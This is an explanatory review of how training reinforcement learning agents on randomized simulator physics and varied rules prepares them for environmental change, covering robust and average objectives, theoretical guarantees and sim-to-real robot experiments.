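# Training agents on many variants of their world: how far domain randomization and varied rules protect against change

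## What does it mean to prepare an agent for change in advance?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a reward. Such agents play board games and video games, steer robots and control the heating and cooling of buildings. Most of them learn in one fixed environment, and their performance can drop sharply if that environment changes after training, for example when a floor gets slippery, a motor wears out or a rule of the game no longer holds. One remedy is to train the agent from the start on many versions of its world, with different layouts, physics or rules, so that a later change resembles something it has already encountered. Roboticists call this domain randomization when they choose a simulator's settings at random. The alternative is to let the agent detect a change after deployment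 and learn to adapt to it. How far preparation can replace this later adaptation matters in practice because a robot that has to fail before it learns may cause expensive damage.

### Environments and their variants

A reinforcement learning problem is usually described as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states the environment can be in, a set of actions the agent can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to the outcome. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions from what it observes, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the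 return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counted for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1.

The standard process is also assumed to be stationary, meaning that its transition and reward functions never change, as Balloch (2024) explains in the doctoral dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*. This is the assumption that fails when the world changes.

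Researchers describe a world that might come in several versions as a family of Markov decision processes instead of a single one. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) collect the environment's parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients, time delays or surface colors, in a vector ξ. Each value of ξ defines one process, and so one variant of the world. A probability distribution p(ξ), the training distribution, sets how often each variant appears in training, and the training range is the set of variants that have any chance of appearing. Most training programs draw a new ξ at the start of each episode and keep it until the episode ends. Muratore and colleagues see no rigorous theoretical justification for this practice, but it gives an agent with a memory time to work out which variant it is in.

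### The yellow key and the blue key

Balloch's NovGrid is a collection of test environments called gridworlds, which are small boards of square cells on which an agent moves one step at a time. In one of them, the agent must pass through a locked door to reach a green goal square, and only a yellow key opens the door. At a moment the agent can't predict, the program changes the rule so that only the blue key works. Nothing on the board shows the change, so the agent can discover it only by acting and getting an unexpected result.

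Suppose training had included both rules and the agent can carry two keys. A policy that always collects both keys before going to the door succeeds under either rule, without identifying which key works. This is robustness, which means performing well after a change without having to identify the change. Here it requires a detour in every episode.

A memory policy can instead try the yellow key and, when the door stays shut, fetch the blue one. Its network keeps a running summary of past observations and actions, so its behavior can change while its weights stay fixed. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, gave a simulated robot arm this kind of memory for pushing a puck across a table. They reasoned that a real robot cannot look up mass and friction but can infer them from how things have moved so far. In the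 gridworld, the memory policy wastes one trip and then goes straight for the blue key for as long as the memory lasts. If the designers clear the memory between episodes, the agent wastes the same trip in every episode.

An agent that has only seen yellow keys, and has not learned to try anything else, can adapt only by changing its weights. It fails for a while, finds the blue key through random exploration, and gradually changes its behavior as its weights are updated. This can fix failures that no one prepared for, but it takes many episodes, and training on the new situation can erase what the network learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Most deployed systems do not keep learning in this way. Balloch cites KataGo, a strong Go program, which lost 14 of 15 games to a strategy that researchers had found against it. Its weights did not change in response to the losses.

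Balloch's performance measures partly separate these responses. "Resilience" compares the agent's best performance before the change with its performance afterwards without adaptation, while "adaptive efficiency" counts the interactions with the environment that the agent needs to settle on good behavior again. The memory policy does not fit clearly under either measure. If adaptation means updating weights, the policy's recovery counts as resilience, even though its behavior changed in response to evidence.

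None of the three responses requires explicitly detecting the change. Balloch divides research on such changes into detection (recognizing that something has changed), characterization (working out what) and adaptation, and points out that an agent can adapt without explicitly detecting or characterizing the change. Online detection mainly helps with timing. With a detector, an operator can leave the weights alone while the world is stable, and start retraining, slow the robot down or call a person when evidence of a change builds up.

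Detecting a change also matters when the change doesn't make the agent fail. Another NovGrid change leaves the door unlocked. An agent that still fetches the key reaches the goal and collects its usual reward, so there is no drop in reward from which it could learn that the key is unnecessary. It has to try the door without a key now and then to find out.

### What can vary, and where a test can fall

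Variants in a training distribution can differ in appearance and layout, such as colors, lighting, and the position of walls and furniture. They can also differ in physical parameters. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 of these, including the mass of every link in the robot arm, the damping of every joint, the puck's friction and the height of the table. Variants can also differ in rules, which are discrete facts about what actions do and what counts as success, such as which key opens a door.

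These call for different things from a policy. Wall color doesn't affect the task, so a good policy ignores it. Friction does, but its effect is gradual, and a cautious push with constant correction will often work across a wide range of values. No such compromise exists for the key, because going for the yellow one is right under one rule and useless under the other. A policy must either spend effort covering both possibilities or find out which rule holds.

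A second distinction is whether the test variants lie within the range used in training. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the common terms, interpolation for tests inside that range and extrapolation for tests outside it. ("Zero-shot" means that the network gets no further training on the new variant.) A robot trained with friction coefficients between 0.5 and 1.0 interpolates at 0.7 and extrapolates at 1.3. When several parameters vary, a test can be inside the range for friction and outside it for mass.

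Both terms apply only to quantities that the designers varied in training. If the simulator contained no wind, a gust is neither inside nor outside the range of wind speeds. It is an unlisted change, meaning one along a dimension that was constant throughout training. Rules are harder to classify because their elements may have no order; blue, for example, does not lie between yellow and red. For rules, "inside the range" has to mean something like a new combination of elements that the training program could have produced, and how much that covers depends on the program.

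### From noisy simulators to domain randomization

The idea of varying the simulator is older than deep learning. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to develop robot controllers. They scored a population of small neural networks on a task and let the better ones reproduce with mutations. Scoring thousands of networks on a physical robot took too long, so they used simulation and encountered the reality gap, the mismatch between a simulator and the machine it imitates.

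In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding random noise to a simulator would help controllers evolved there carry over to a real robot. They evolved controllers for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, in simulations with no noise, the amount of noise they had measured on the real robot, and double that amount. They then scored, out of ten, how closely each controller's behavior on the real robot matched its behavior in simulation.

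| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Steering toward a lamp | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Each mark is an average over only five controllers, and the researchers gave the marks themselves, so the numbers are rough. The individual failures are more informative. One controller from the noiseless simulator circled its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time, which the real robot could not do. A controller from the double-noise simulator depended on the extra noise to push its light sensors over a threshold. On the real robot, it jittered from side to side and barely approached the lamp.

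In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) argued that the simulator itself has to differ from trial to trial, because controllers evolve to depend on noise that is present in every trial, just as they do on any other reliable feature of the simulator. He varied the features that a controller was supposed to use by small amounts, and everything else so heavily that no controller could benefit from using it. He conjectured that if this is done properly, "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" the simulation is.

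His test was a T-shaped maze in which a light shone from one side of the corridor and the robot had to turn to that side at the junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code with two lookup tables, and it did not contain a proper T-junction. One evolved network, loaded onto a real Khepera robot, made the correct turn in all 60 trials. Twenty of those trials took place in a corridor 11 centimeters wide, what would now be called a small extrapolation, since the simulated corridors were never narrower than 13 centimeters.

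Two decades later the same idea returned with deep networks and camera images. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a drone to avoid collisions using only simulated hallways with random textures, lighting and furniture. In two university buildings it flew about 219 meters and collided ten times. A simpler controller, which had learned only to recognize free space one meter ahead, collided twenty times over nearly the same distance. Both controllers were trained in the randomized simulator, so this difference is evidence for reinforcement learning rather than for randomization. The evidence for randomization comes from a side experiment on 620 real images with depth measurements. A network trained on random textures identified free space better than one trained on the same hallways with fixed textures. It also did better than a network trained on a realistic reconstruction of a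 hallway in one of the buildings shown in the test images.

On two flights, the drone met objects that were missing from its training simulator. It rose step by step along a staircase until it reached a safety limit on its altitude, but it flew straight into a reflective glass door. Both were unlisted changes, and the designers could not have told from the list of randomized features which one the drone could handle.

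The name "domain randomization" came a year later, in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network to locate objects on a table from a single webcam picture. For every training image, the simulator drew new textures, lights and camera positions and added up to ten distracting objects. The images were not meant to look realistic, and their surfaces were flat colors, gradients and checkerboards. The average error was about 1.5 centimeters on 480 real photographs, against 0.3 to 0.5 on simulated ones, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects among clutter. The network learned from labeled images and not from reward, so it was closer to an agent's vision system than to a full agent. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) credits the team with introducing the technique, though Tobin and colleagues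 listed several predecessors, including the drone work.

Tobin and colleagues also gave the hope behind the method its usual wording, that if the simulated scenes differ enough from one another, reality may look to the network like "just another variation". If the variants are spread widely enough, reality will fall somewhere among them, and the network will only have to interpolate. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) reports that practitioners usually begin by building a simulator close to the real system and calibrating it, so that the random variants surround the real conditions. However widely the variants are spread, they can't include effects for which the simulator has no parameters. Tobin and colleagues mention gear backlash, wear and tear and the flow of fluids as effects that the simulators of the time left out.

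Jakobi argued instead that it was enough to make irrelevant features so unreliable that successful controllers ignored them, even if none of the variants matched reality. Where this works, it protects against more changes than coverage does, since a policy that ignores wall color is unaffected by colors it never saw in training. But it doesn't protect against changes in things that matter to the task, such as which key opens the door.

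### Changes that nobody saw coming

Balloch defines a novelty as "a sudden, unanticipatable, previously unseen change in an interactive environment", one that turns the agent's training environment into a different one. Taken literally, this definition rules out preparation. If designers can list a change, they have anticipated it, and once they include it in training, the agent will have seen it. Whether a change is novel therefore depends on the agent's history as much as on the change itself. The swap from yellow to blue is a novelty for an agent that has only met yellow keys, but not for one trained with the working key chosen at random.

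But we can't tell from the definition whether preparation helps, because an agent can cope with things it has never seen, as the drone did on the staircase. Balloch accepts that broad training tends to make agents less sensitive even to changes they have never encountered, but doubts that it can make adaptation unnecessary in complex worlds. The disagreement is over how much broad training protects an agent against a change nobody planned for.

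## What does training over many variants optimize?

In a single environment, the better of two policies is the one with the higher return. With many variants, each policy has a separate return for each variant, and a policy that does better on slippery floors may do worse on rough ones. The designers therefore need a rule that combines these returns into one number for training to increase. The rule they choose determines which variants the agent will handle well.

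### Averages and worst cases

Domain randomization maximizes the average. If J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π in the variant with parameters ξ, and p is the training distribution, the objective is

maximize over π: E_{ξ∼p} [ J(π, ξ) ]

where E stands for the average over variants drawn from p. Nobody has to compute this average, since raising the return in one randomly drawn variant after another pushes it up over time. How often each variant appears therefore matters as much as the training range. If a variant makes up 1% of episodes, a policy that gains one point of return in all the others can lose up to 99 points in the rare one and still come out no worse.

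Robust Markov decision processes leave the probabilities out. The designers specify only a set U of worlds they consider possible, called the uncertainty set, and look for the policy whose worst result in that set is best:

maximize over π: min_{ξ∈U} J(π, ξ)

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats optimizing for the worst case as a two-player game in which the agent chooses a policy and an adversary then picks the most damaging dynamics in the set of variants. How often each variant occurs doesn't matter in this game, so a single rare variant can determine the whole policy.

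The worst-case problem is also strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, according to *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the dynamics of each state separately. If the set is also convex (it contains every mixture of its members), there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose its actions at random, according to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023). But rectangularity fits many physical parameters badly. A robot has the same mass in every state, but a rectangular adversary can make it heavy in one state and light in the next, so the resulting policy guards against worlds that can't exist.

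*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) uses an objective between these two. It maximizes the average return over the worst fraction ε of variants, known as the conditional value at risk. With ε = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as ε shrinks toward zero it approaches the worst case. The program draws a batch of variants, runs an episode in each, and updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns. This only approximates the objective, because an unlucky episode in an easy variant can end up among the worst. A small ε also made learning unstable at the start, perhaps because the policy had not yet found any good behavior to reinforce, so Rajeswaran and colleagues began with ε = 1 and lowered it later. They lowered it to 0.1 in their main tests, where a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop with a wide range of torso masses.

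### The key and the door in numbers

The locked door from the previous section shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the yellow key opens the door in 80% of variants and the blue key in the other 20%. The working key stays the same throughout an episode, the agent can't see which one it is, and each attempt subtracts 1 from the agent's reward. An agent that is told which key works needs exactly one attempt.

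An agent with memory tries yellow first and, if that fails, blue. On average it needs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 attempts.

An agent without memory does worse because, after a failed attempt, it sees the same closed door as before and chooses in the same way again. If it always tries yellow, it never gets through in a fifth of the variants, so it has to choose at random. If it tries yellow with probability x each time, it needs 1/x attempts on average where yellow works and 1/(1 − x) where blue works, so its average over all variants is 0.8/x + 0.2/(1 − x). This is smallest when x/(1 − x) = √(0.8/0.2) = 2, which gives x = 2/3 and an average of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 attempts.

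Under the worst-case objective, the best policy performs equally well on both kinds of variant. An agent without memory achieves this by trying each key half the time, which takes an average of 2 attempts whichever key works. The worst-fraction objective gives the same policy for any ε up to 40%. With ε = 50%, the best policy without memory tries the yellow key about 55% of the time.

| Policy | Attempts if yellow works | Attempts if blue works | Average over the training distribution |
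|---|---|---|---|
| Told the rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory, best average | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Memory, best worst case | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No memory, best average | 1.5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| No memory, best worst half | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| No memory, best worst case | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Among agents with memory, the one with the best worst case picks its first key by a coin toss and switches if that key fails. Giving the agent memory saves more attempts here than any change of objective.

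This is consistent with the result that a worst-case agent can ignore its history, because that result relies on the set of worlds being convex. A set that contains only "yellow works" and "blue works" isn't convex. Making it convex adds locks that open for the yellow key with some probability on each try and for the blue key otherwise. If a lock's working key is set by a fresh coin toss at every attempt, past failures carry no information, and no policy can do better than 2 attempts on average. Memory loses its value in the worst case only because the larger set includes worlds like this one, where there is nothing to learn.

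Now suppose that only a green key works. Green keys were on the board during training, but trying one always used up an attempt and never earned anything, so none of the policies in the table is trained to try one. The worst-case objective doesn't help, because it covers only the listed variants. The agent with memory tries yellow and blue, then faces a situation that never came up in training, so what it does next depends on how its network generalizes.

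If the designers had made green the working key in just 1% of variants and yellow in 79%, the agent with memory would try green third, and its average would rise from 1.2 attempts to 1.22. The best average for an agent without memory would rise from 1.8 to about 2.06, and that agent would need about 14 attempts on average whenever green was the right key. With memory, preparing for a rare rule adds little to the average number of attempts, provided that the designers include that rule in the training variants.

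### Hidden variation and the value of information

Within any one variant, the best policy needs no memory, because the current state contains everything that matters. But when the program draws a variant at random and the agent isn't shown which one, the task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent has to act without seeing part of the state, in this case the variant's identity. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues call this setup a latent Markov decision process and point out that its best policy generally depends on the history.

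In the Bayes-adaptive view of reinforcement learning, the agent uses its history to infer which variant it is in. It starts with a belief, a probability for each possible variant, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. At the door, one failed attempt with the yellow key raises the probability that the blue key works from 0.2 to 1. The belief about friction changes more gradually, since each slip makes low values only somewhat more likely. If we count the belief as part of the state, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again, and its best policy chooses actions both for their reward and for what the agent can learn from them. Solving this problem exactly is infeasible except in very simple cases. A policy with memory, trained by domain randomization, is a practical approximation in which the network's learned summary of the past replaces the belief.

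*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) showed that the same problem arises even when the agent can see everything. In its example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favors the map. In a new zoo the map still shows where the otters are, but the robot may misread it because it doesn't know enough to read new maps reliably. If it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would have been better.

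Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge of its world. Many worlds are consistent with what the agent met in training. Each test episode is like drawing one of them according to its probability given the training data, then having the agent act without knowing which it is in. They prove that a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in this problem, provided that the true world comes from the prior used to calculate those probabilities.

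Their experiment resembles the door with ten keys. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must guess which of ten categories it belongs to. Each wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has used 20 steps. The researchers trained a standard algorithm, a deep Q-network, on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. When its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until the steps ran out. Two alternatives performed equally well in training but did better on the new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the categories from most to least likely.

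The mathematics is also the same. An agent that remembers its guesses does best by trying answers from most to least likely. If the agent has no memory and there is no discounting, the best policy is to choose each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. In the door example, those chances are 0.8 and 0.2, and their square roots are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the agent should choose the more likely answer two-thirds of the time.

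Adding randomness to a policy is not a general substitute. Ghosh and colleagues construct cases in which standard methods of encouraging random actions do arbitrarily badly, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation. They also show that the best policy may take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible worlds. Looking through the windows is an intuitive example, since a robot that knew where the otters were would not need to look.

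LEEP puts the idea into practice by training four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizing each for disagreeing with a combination of all four. The combined policy has no memory, but where the four disagree, it gives several actions a chance of being chosen. The experiments used four games from Procgen, a benchmark whose levels a program generates at random. After training on 200 levels per game, LEEP scored clearly higher on new levels than a standard algorithm in three games and about the same in the fourth.

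Unlike uncertainty about the key, this kind of uncertainty can be removed by training on enough zoos, because the robot can learn to read any map of the same kind. However long an agent trains, it still has to find out during each new episode which key works.

### What the theorems promise

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) restates the original hope behind domain randomization as a condition, that the policy will be able to perform in the target environment if the variants cover that environment's true dynamics. In the key example, a memoryless agent that always tries yellow fails in a fifth of the variants it trained on, so coverage isn't enough. The formal results need further assumptions, and their main guarantees also assume coverage.

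Chen and colleagues study the gap in real-world return between the best possible policy and the policy that domain randomization produces. They assume that training finds the history-dependent policy with the best average return over the variants, and that one of the simulator's variants is the real environment. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. This rules out mistakes that can't be undone, so their theorem doesn't cover a robot that can break itself. They give an example where this last assumption fails and the gap grows in proportion to the length of the episode, which is about as badly as possible.

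With M variants and episodes of H steps, they prove that the gap is at most of the order

D · √(M³ · H · log(MH))

Since this grows more slowly than H, the average loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. The agent loses reward early on while it identifies its world, then benefits from knowing it for the rest of the episode. If every pair of variants differs clearly in at least one situation, the agent can identify the right one quickly, and the total loss grows only with powers of the logarithm of H. A policy without memory can't identify its world this way, and Chen and colleagues conclude that its loss may grow in proportion to H.

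The proof starts from a different policy, designed by hand. In the easier case, this policy visits the most informative situations, eliminates variants that don't fit, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. Suppose it loses at most C in every variant. The policy from domain randomization has the lowest average loss, so its average can't exceed C either, and its total loss over the M variants is at most M × C. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any single variant is also at most M × C.

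That last step also makes the guarantee numerically weak. With 100 variants, and ignoring D, the logarithm and constant factors, the general bound is useful only for episodes of more than a million steps. For continuous parameters such as friction, the bound uses the probability of drawing a variant close to the real one instead of M. It divides by this probability, so it gets worse as close matches become rarer. It also requires the policy's return to change smoothly with the parameters near their real-world values.

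*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gets sharper results for a simpler problem. In linear quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in the state and input. The designer doesn't know the system's parameters, but can estimate them from N experiments before choosing a fixed controller. The designer can then treat the estimate as exact, minimize the worst-case cost over a region of plausible values around it (robust control), or minimize the average cost over that region (domain randomization).

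One of their examples shows the danger of trusting the estimate. Without control, the system's state grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, but the estimate from experiments is 1.01. The controller that is optimal for the estimate subtracts 0.0424 from this factor. That lowers it to about 0.97 on the estimated system, where the state settles, but only to about 1.008 on the real system, where the state still grows without limit. A robust controller designed for a range that includes the true value prevents this growth.

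Averaging can also rule out controllers that fail to stabilize even a small share of the sampled systems, because an unstable system has infinite cost here, which makes the average infinite. In most reinforcement learning tasks, a fall adds only a finite amount to the cost, so a good average can hide some falls.

Fujinami and colleagues prove that the performance gap between domain randomization and the best controller for the true system shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the amount of data. This matches the best rate any method can achieve, up to a constant factor. Their bound for robust control also shrinks as 1/N but is generally larger. Robust control has an advantage when data are scarce, because it can stabilize the system from a rough estimate. In a simulated three-dimensional system, domain randomization needed fewer experiments than treating the estimate as exact. The theory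 doesn't yet explain this, and the proof actually requires more data for domain randomization.

The controller in this work has no memory, which may seem surprising after the result of Chen and colleagues. Memory would add little when N is large, because the experiments take place before deployment and the range of sampled systems shrinks as N grows, leaving little uncertainty to resolve. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) adds an algorithm for finding such a controller. At every step, the algorithm keeps the sampled systems stable and lowers their average cost. The paper lists systems that change over time among its open problems.

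Here too, the true system must be one of the candidates. Fujinami and colleagues assume the system is linear, so with enough data the sampled region very probably contains it. They note that practitioners value domain randomization largely because it seems to work even when the simulator is wrong in other ways, but they leave that case to future work.

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study fitting the training distribution to recordings from the real system. The method chooses a distribution over simulator parameters, such as a bell curve with adjustable center and width, to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible. Their main theorems assume that some simulator setting reproduces the real system exactly and that the recordings contain enough information to distinguish it from the others. Under these assumptions,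 the fitted distribution closes in on that setting as recordings accumulate.

Fitting the training distribution to the recordings helps with the weak step in the proof by Chen and colleagues. The true variant's loss can be up to M times the average when it has a 1-in-M share of the distribution, but at most twice the average when the fitted distribution gives it at least half the probability. However, concentrating the distribution in this way also removes variety from training. In the limit, the agent trains only on the world in the recordings and is no better prepared for a later change than an agent trained without randomization.

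Fickinger and colleagues also consider a real world that no setting of the simulator reproduces. The fitted distribution then approaches the best available match, and the loss in the real world is at most the policy's loss in the fitted simulator plus 4H²Δ. Δ is the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the real and simulated probabilities of what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an episode has 1,000 steps (H = 1,000) with a reward of at most 1 each, no policy can lose more than 1,000, so the bound is useful only if Δ is below 1 in 4,000. A small error in friction might meet this condition if the real system is noisy enough to blur the difference. If the green key never opens the door in the simulator but always does in reality, Δ is 1 and the bound gives no useful limit on the loss.

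## How well does randomized physics carry robots from simulation to reality?

The guarantees in the previous section apply when the real world matches one of the training variants, or comes very close. No simulator matches a real robot exactly, because every simulator simplifies the robot's friction, contacts and delays. Experiments on real robot arms, hands and legs test whether domain randomization works anyway.

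### From a table of ranges to a walking robot

A training run begins with a list of quantities to vary and a range for each. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ODYSSEY*, published such a list for a 15-kilogram four-legged robot with an arm on its back. These are its main entries:

| Quantity | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| Mass of the robot's body | 5 kg lighter to 5 kg heavier |
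| Motor gains | 80% to 120% of the default |
| Extra mass at the gripper | 0 to 0.2 kg |
| Sudden pushes, lengthwise and sideways | up to 0.5 m/s |
| Joint angles at the start | 50% to 150% of the default |

Fifty times a second, the network in this system outputs a target angle for each of 18 joints. A simpler controller then drives the motors, applying more torque the further a joint is from its target angle. The controller's gain sets how strongly it responds.

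The training program draws a value from each range, usually a new one for each episode, and trains the network in the resulting simulation. *DexMimicAnything* (2026), a system for handling objects with a robot hand, instead runs 16,384 simulations in parallel and draws the physics of each only once. Sensor noise and hidden tracking markers still change at every step.

After training, engineers copy the network to the robot without changing its weights. Wang and colleagues' policy receives its commands, the joint angles and speeds, the direction of gravity, a map of the ground's height and its own last action. Because its memory goes back no further than that action, it has to rely mostly on robustness. In real trials with five objects, the robot walked to the objects and picked them up, but it sometimes missed small ones because its arm control and vision were not accurate enough.

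Their list doesn't include delays or sensor noise, which many other teams vary. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) delays a legged robot's measurements of the ground by up to 60 milliseconds. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes training a humanoid robot with commands that arrive up to 100 milliseconds late.

### Pushing a puck and turning a block

Peng and colleagues did little to match their simulator to the real arm. When they sent the same commands to both, the joints followed clearly different paths. They made up for this by randomizing the simulator's physics over wide ranges: a quarter to four times the default mass for each part of the arm, a fifth to twenty times the default joint damping, and a friction coefficient between 0.1 and 5 for the puck. A trial succeeded if the puck ended within 7 centimeters of its target.

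| Network | Randomized physics | Success in varied simulations | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | Yes | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Given the last eight steps | Yes | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Without memory | Yes | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Without memory | No | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Among networks without memory, randomization raised success on the real arm from none of 10 trials to 8 of 12, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A network with memory, also trained with randomization, succeeded in 25 of 28 trials, but its advantage over the 8 of 12 could be luck. The comparison didn't include a network with memory trained in fixed physics, so we can't tell how well memory would work without randomization.

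The team then retrained the memory network, leaving out one kind of variation at a time. Success fell to 64% with fixed arm masses and to 48% with fixed puck friction. The largest drops were to 29% with a fixed time between actions (a stand-in for control delay) and to 25% without sensor noise.

A year later, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used the method on a harder problem in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). A five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. Each trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets, and the score was the number of targets reached.

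The researchers calibrated the simulator, but it still turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons, and it treated all contacts as rigid, so no choice of mass or friction could make it match the real hand. They therefore added rough imitations of missing effects, in addition to randomizing the physics. These included action delays, slack in the motors, tracking markers that froze, and small random forces on the block. To see which additions mattered, they trained five policies and ran ten trials of each on the real hand, alternating between policies in case the hand changed during testing.

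| Left out of training | Median score on the real hand |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Randomized physics | 2 |
| Imitated effects | 2 |
| All of these | 0 |

Randomized physics helped little here without the imitated effects. The random forces don't reproduce any particular feature of the real hand, but they make it harder for a policy to depend on the block moving exactly as the simulator predicts. This fits Jakobi's argument about unreliable features better than the idea of surrounding reality with variants. Sensor noise in training mattered more when cameras replaced the very precise motion-tracking system. The median was then 11.5 with the noise and 3.5 without it.

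Policies without memory had medians of only 3 and 3.5, though Andrychowicz and colleagues tested them at a different time from the memory policy. The memory held information about the current variant. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell 80% of the time from the network's internal state whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

Learning the task in fixed physics took about 3 years of simulated experience, while reaching the same performance with full randomization took about 100. On a cluster of 384 machines, training took 50 hours instead of 1.5. The policy still did better in simulation, where its median score was 50, than on the real hand. Locking one wrist joint, a change unrelated to randomization, raised the median on the real hand substantially, to 28.5. In a later project with a hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube, OpenAI had the training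 program widen the randomization ranges automatically as the policy improved.

### A robot that walked without it

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, in a simulator with fixed physics. The real robot then walked, trotted and paced without further training. This was surprising because another team's policies for similar gaits had failed on the same robot when transferred directly.

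Two design choices explained much of the difference. The new policies received an estimate of the body's velocity, which helped them correct a sideways drift before the robot fell. They also used a motor gain of 40, compared with the earlier team's 220. A low gain lets a joint give way when a foot hits the ground too early or too late, whereas a high gain keeps pushing the joint hard toward its target angle, so an unexpected contact can unbalance the robot.

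To test this, the researchers trained pacing policies without the velocity estimate and trotting policies with a gain of 160. All of them failed on the real robot, whether or not training randomized mass, inertia, gain and delay. Randomization often reduced robustness even in simulation. Without the velocity estimate, the pacing robot could carry 18 kilograms of extra mass after training in fixed physics, but only 9 after training with randomization. With the better design, randomization lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second.

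Delay was the exception. In simulation and on the robot, a policy trained in fixed physics failed once its commands arrived more than 17 milliseconds late, while one trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds could handle 32. But the Laikago's actual delay was under 4 milliseconds, so it didn't need this protection.

Xie and colleagues concluded that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. Their training did have one source of variety, random noise in the actions, which pushed the robot into states it would otherwise have missed. They also expected faster movements such as jumping to be harder to transfer. Their result is compatible with OpenAI's because the errors in the Laikago's simulator were small enough for a well-designed policy to handle, whereas the simulated hand differed from the real one in its basic mechanics.

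### Measuring first, randomizing the rest

If engineers can measure a simulator's errors, they can correct them instead of training a policy to tolerate them. In *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), a legged robot moves its joints in the air for about 20 seconds, and a search program finds simulator settings that reproduce the recorded motion. The program fits four numbers per joint, including friction and damping, plus one overall delay, for a total of 49 numbers on a robot with 12 joints. Real robots walked using policies trained in the fitted simulator without randomized dynamics, and a 4-kilogram robot climbed stairs.

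A learned component can also replace an inaccurate part of the simulator. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a four-legged Unitree Go1 had serious transfer problems despite randomized friction and mass, until the engineers added a small neural network that imitates its motors. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that early work on four-legged robots also needed a better motor model before randomization was enough.

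*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared measuring with randomizing in a small experiment where a second simulator, with a hidden mass and length, stood in for a real pendulum. Policies trained on the engineers' initial guess had an average return of −771, where higher is better. With ten measurement runs, the average rose to −344. Training without measurement, over a wide range that included the true values, gave −749. Each policy trained this way had to work for every pendulum in the range, and it did poorly on the one with the hidden mass and length.

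This case suited measurement because only two numbers were unknown, and the right values made the simulator exact. Measurement can also go wrong. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated a two-legged robot on a slippery floor. Fitting the simulator to recorded movements gave a friction coefficient of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and policies trained on that estimate failed every test.

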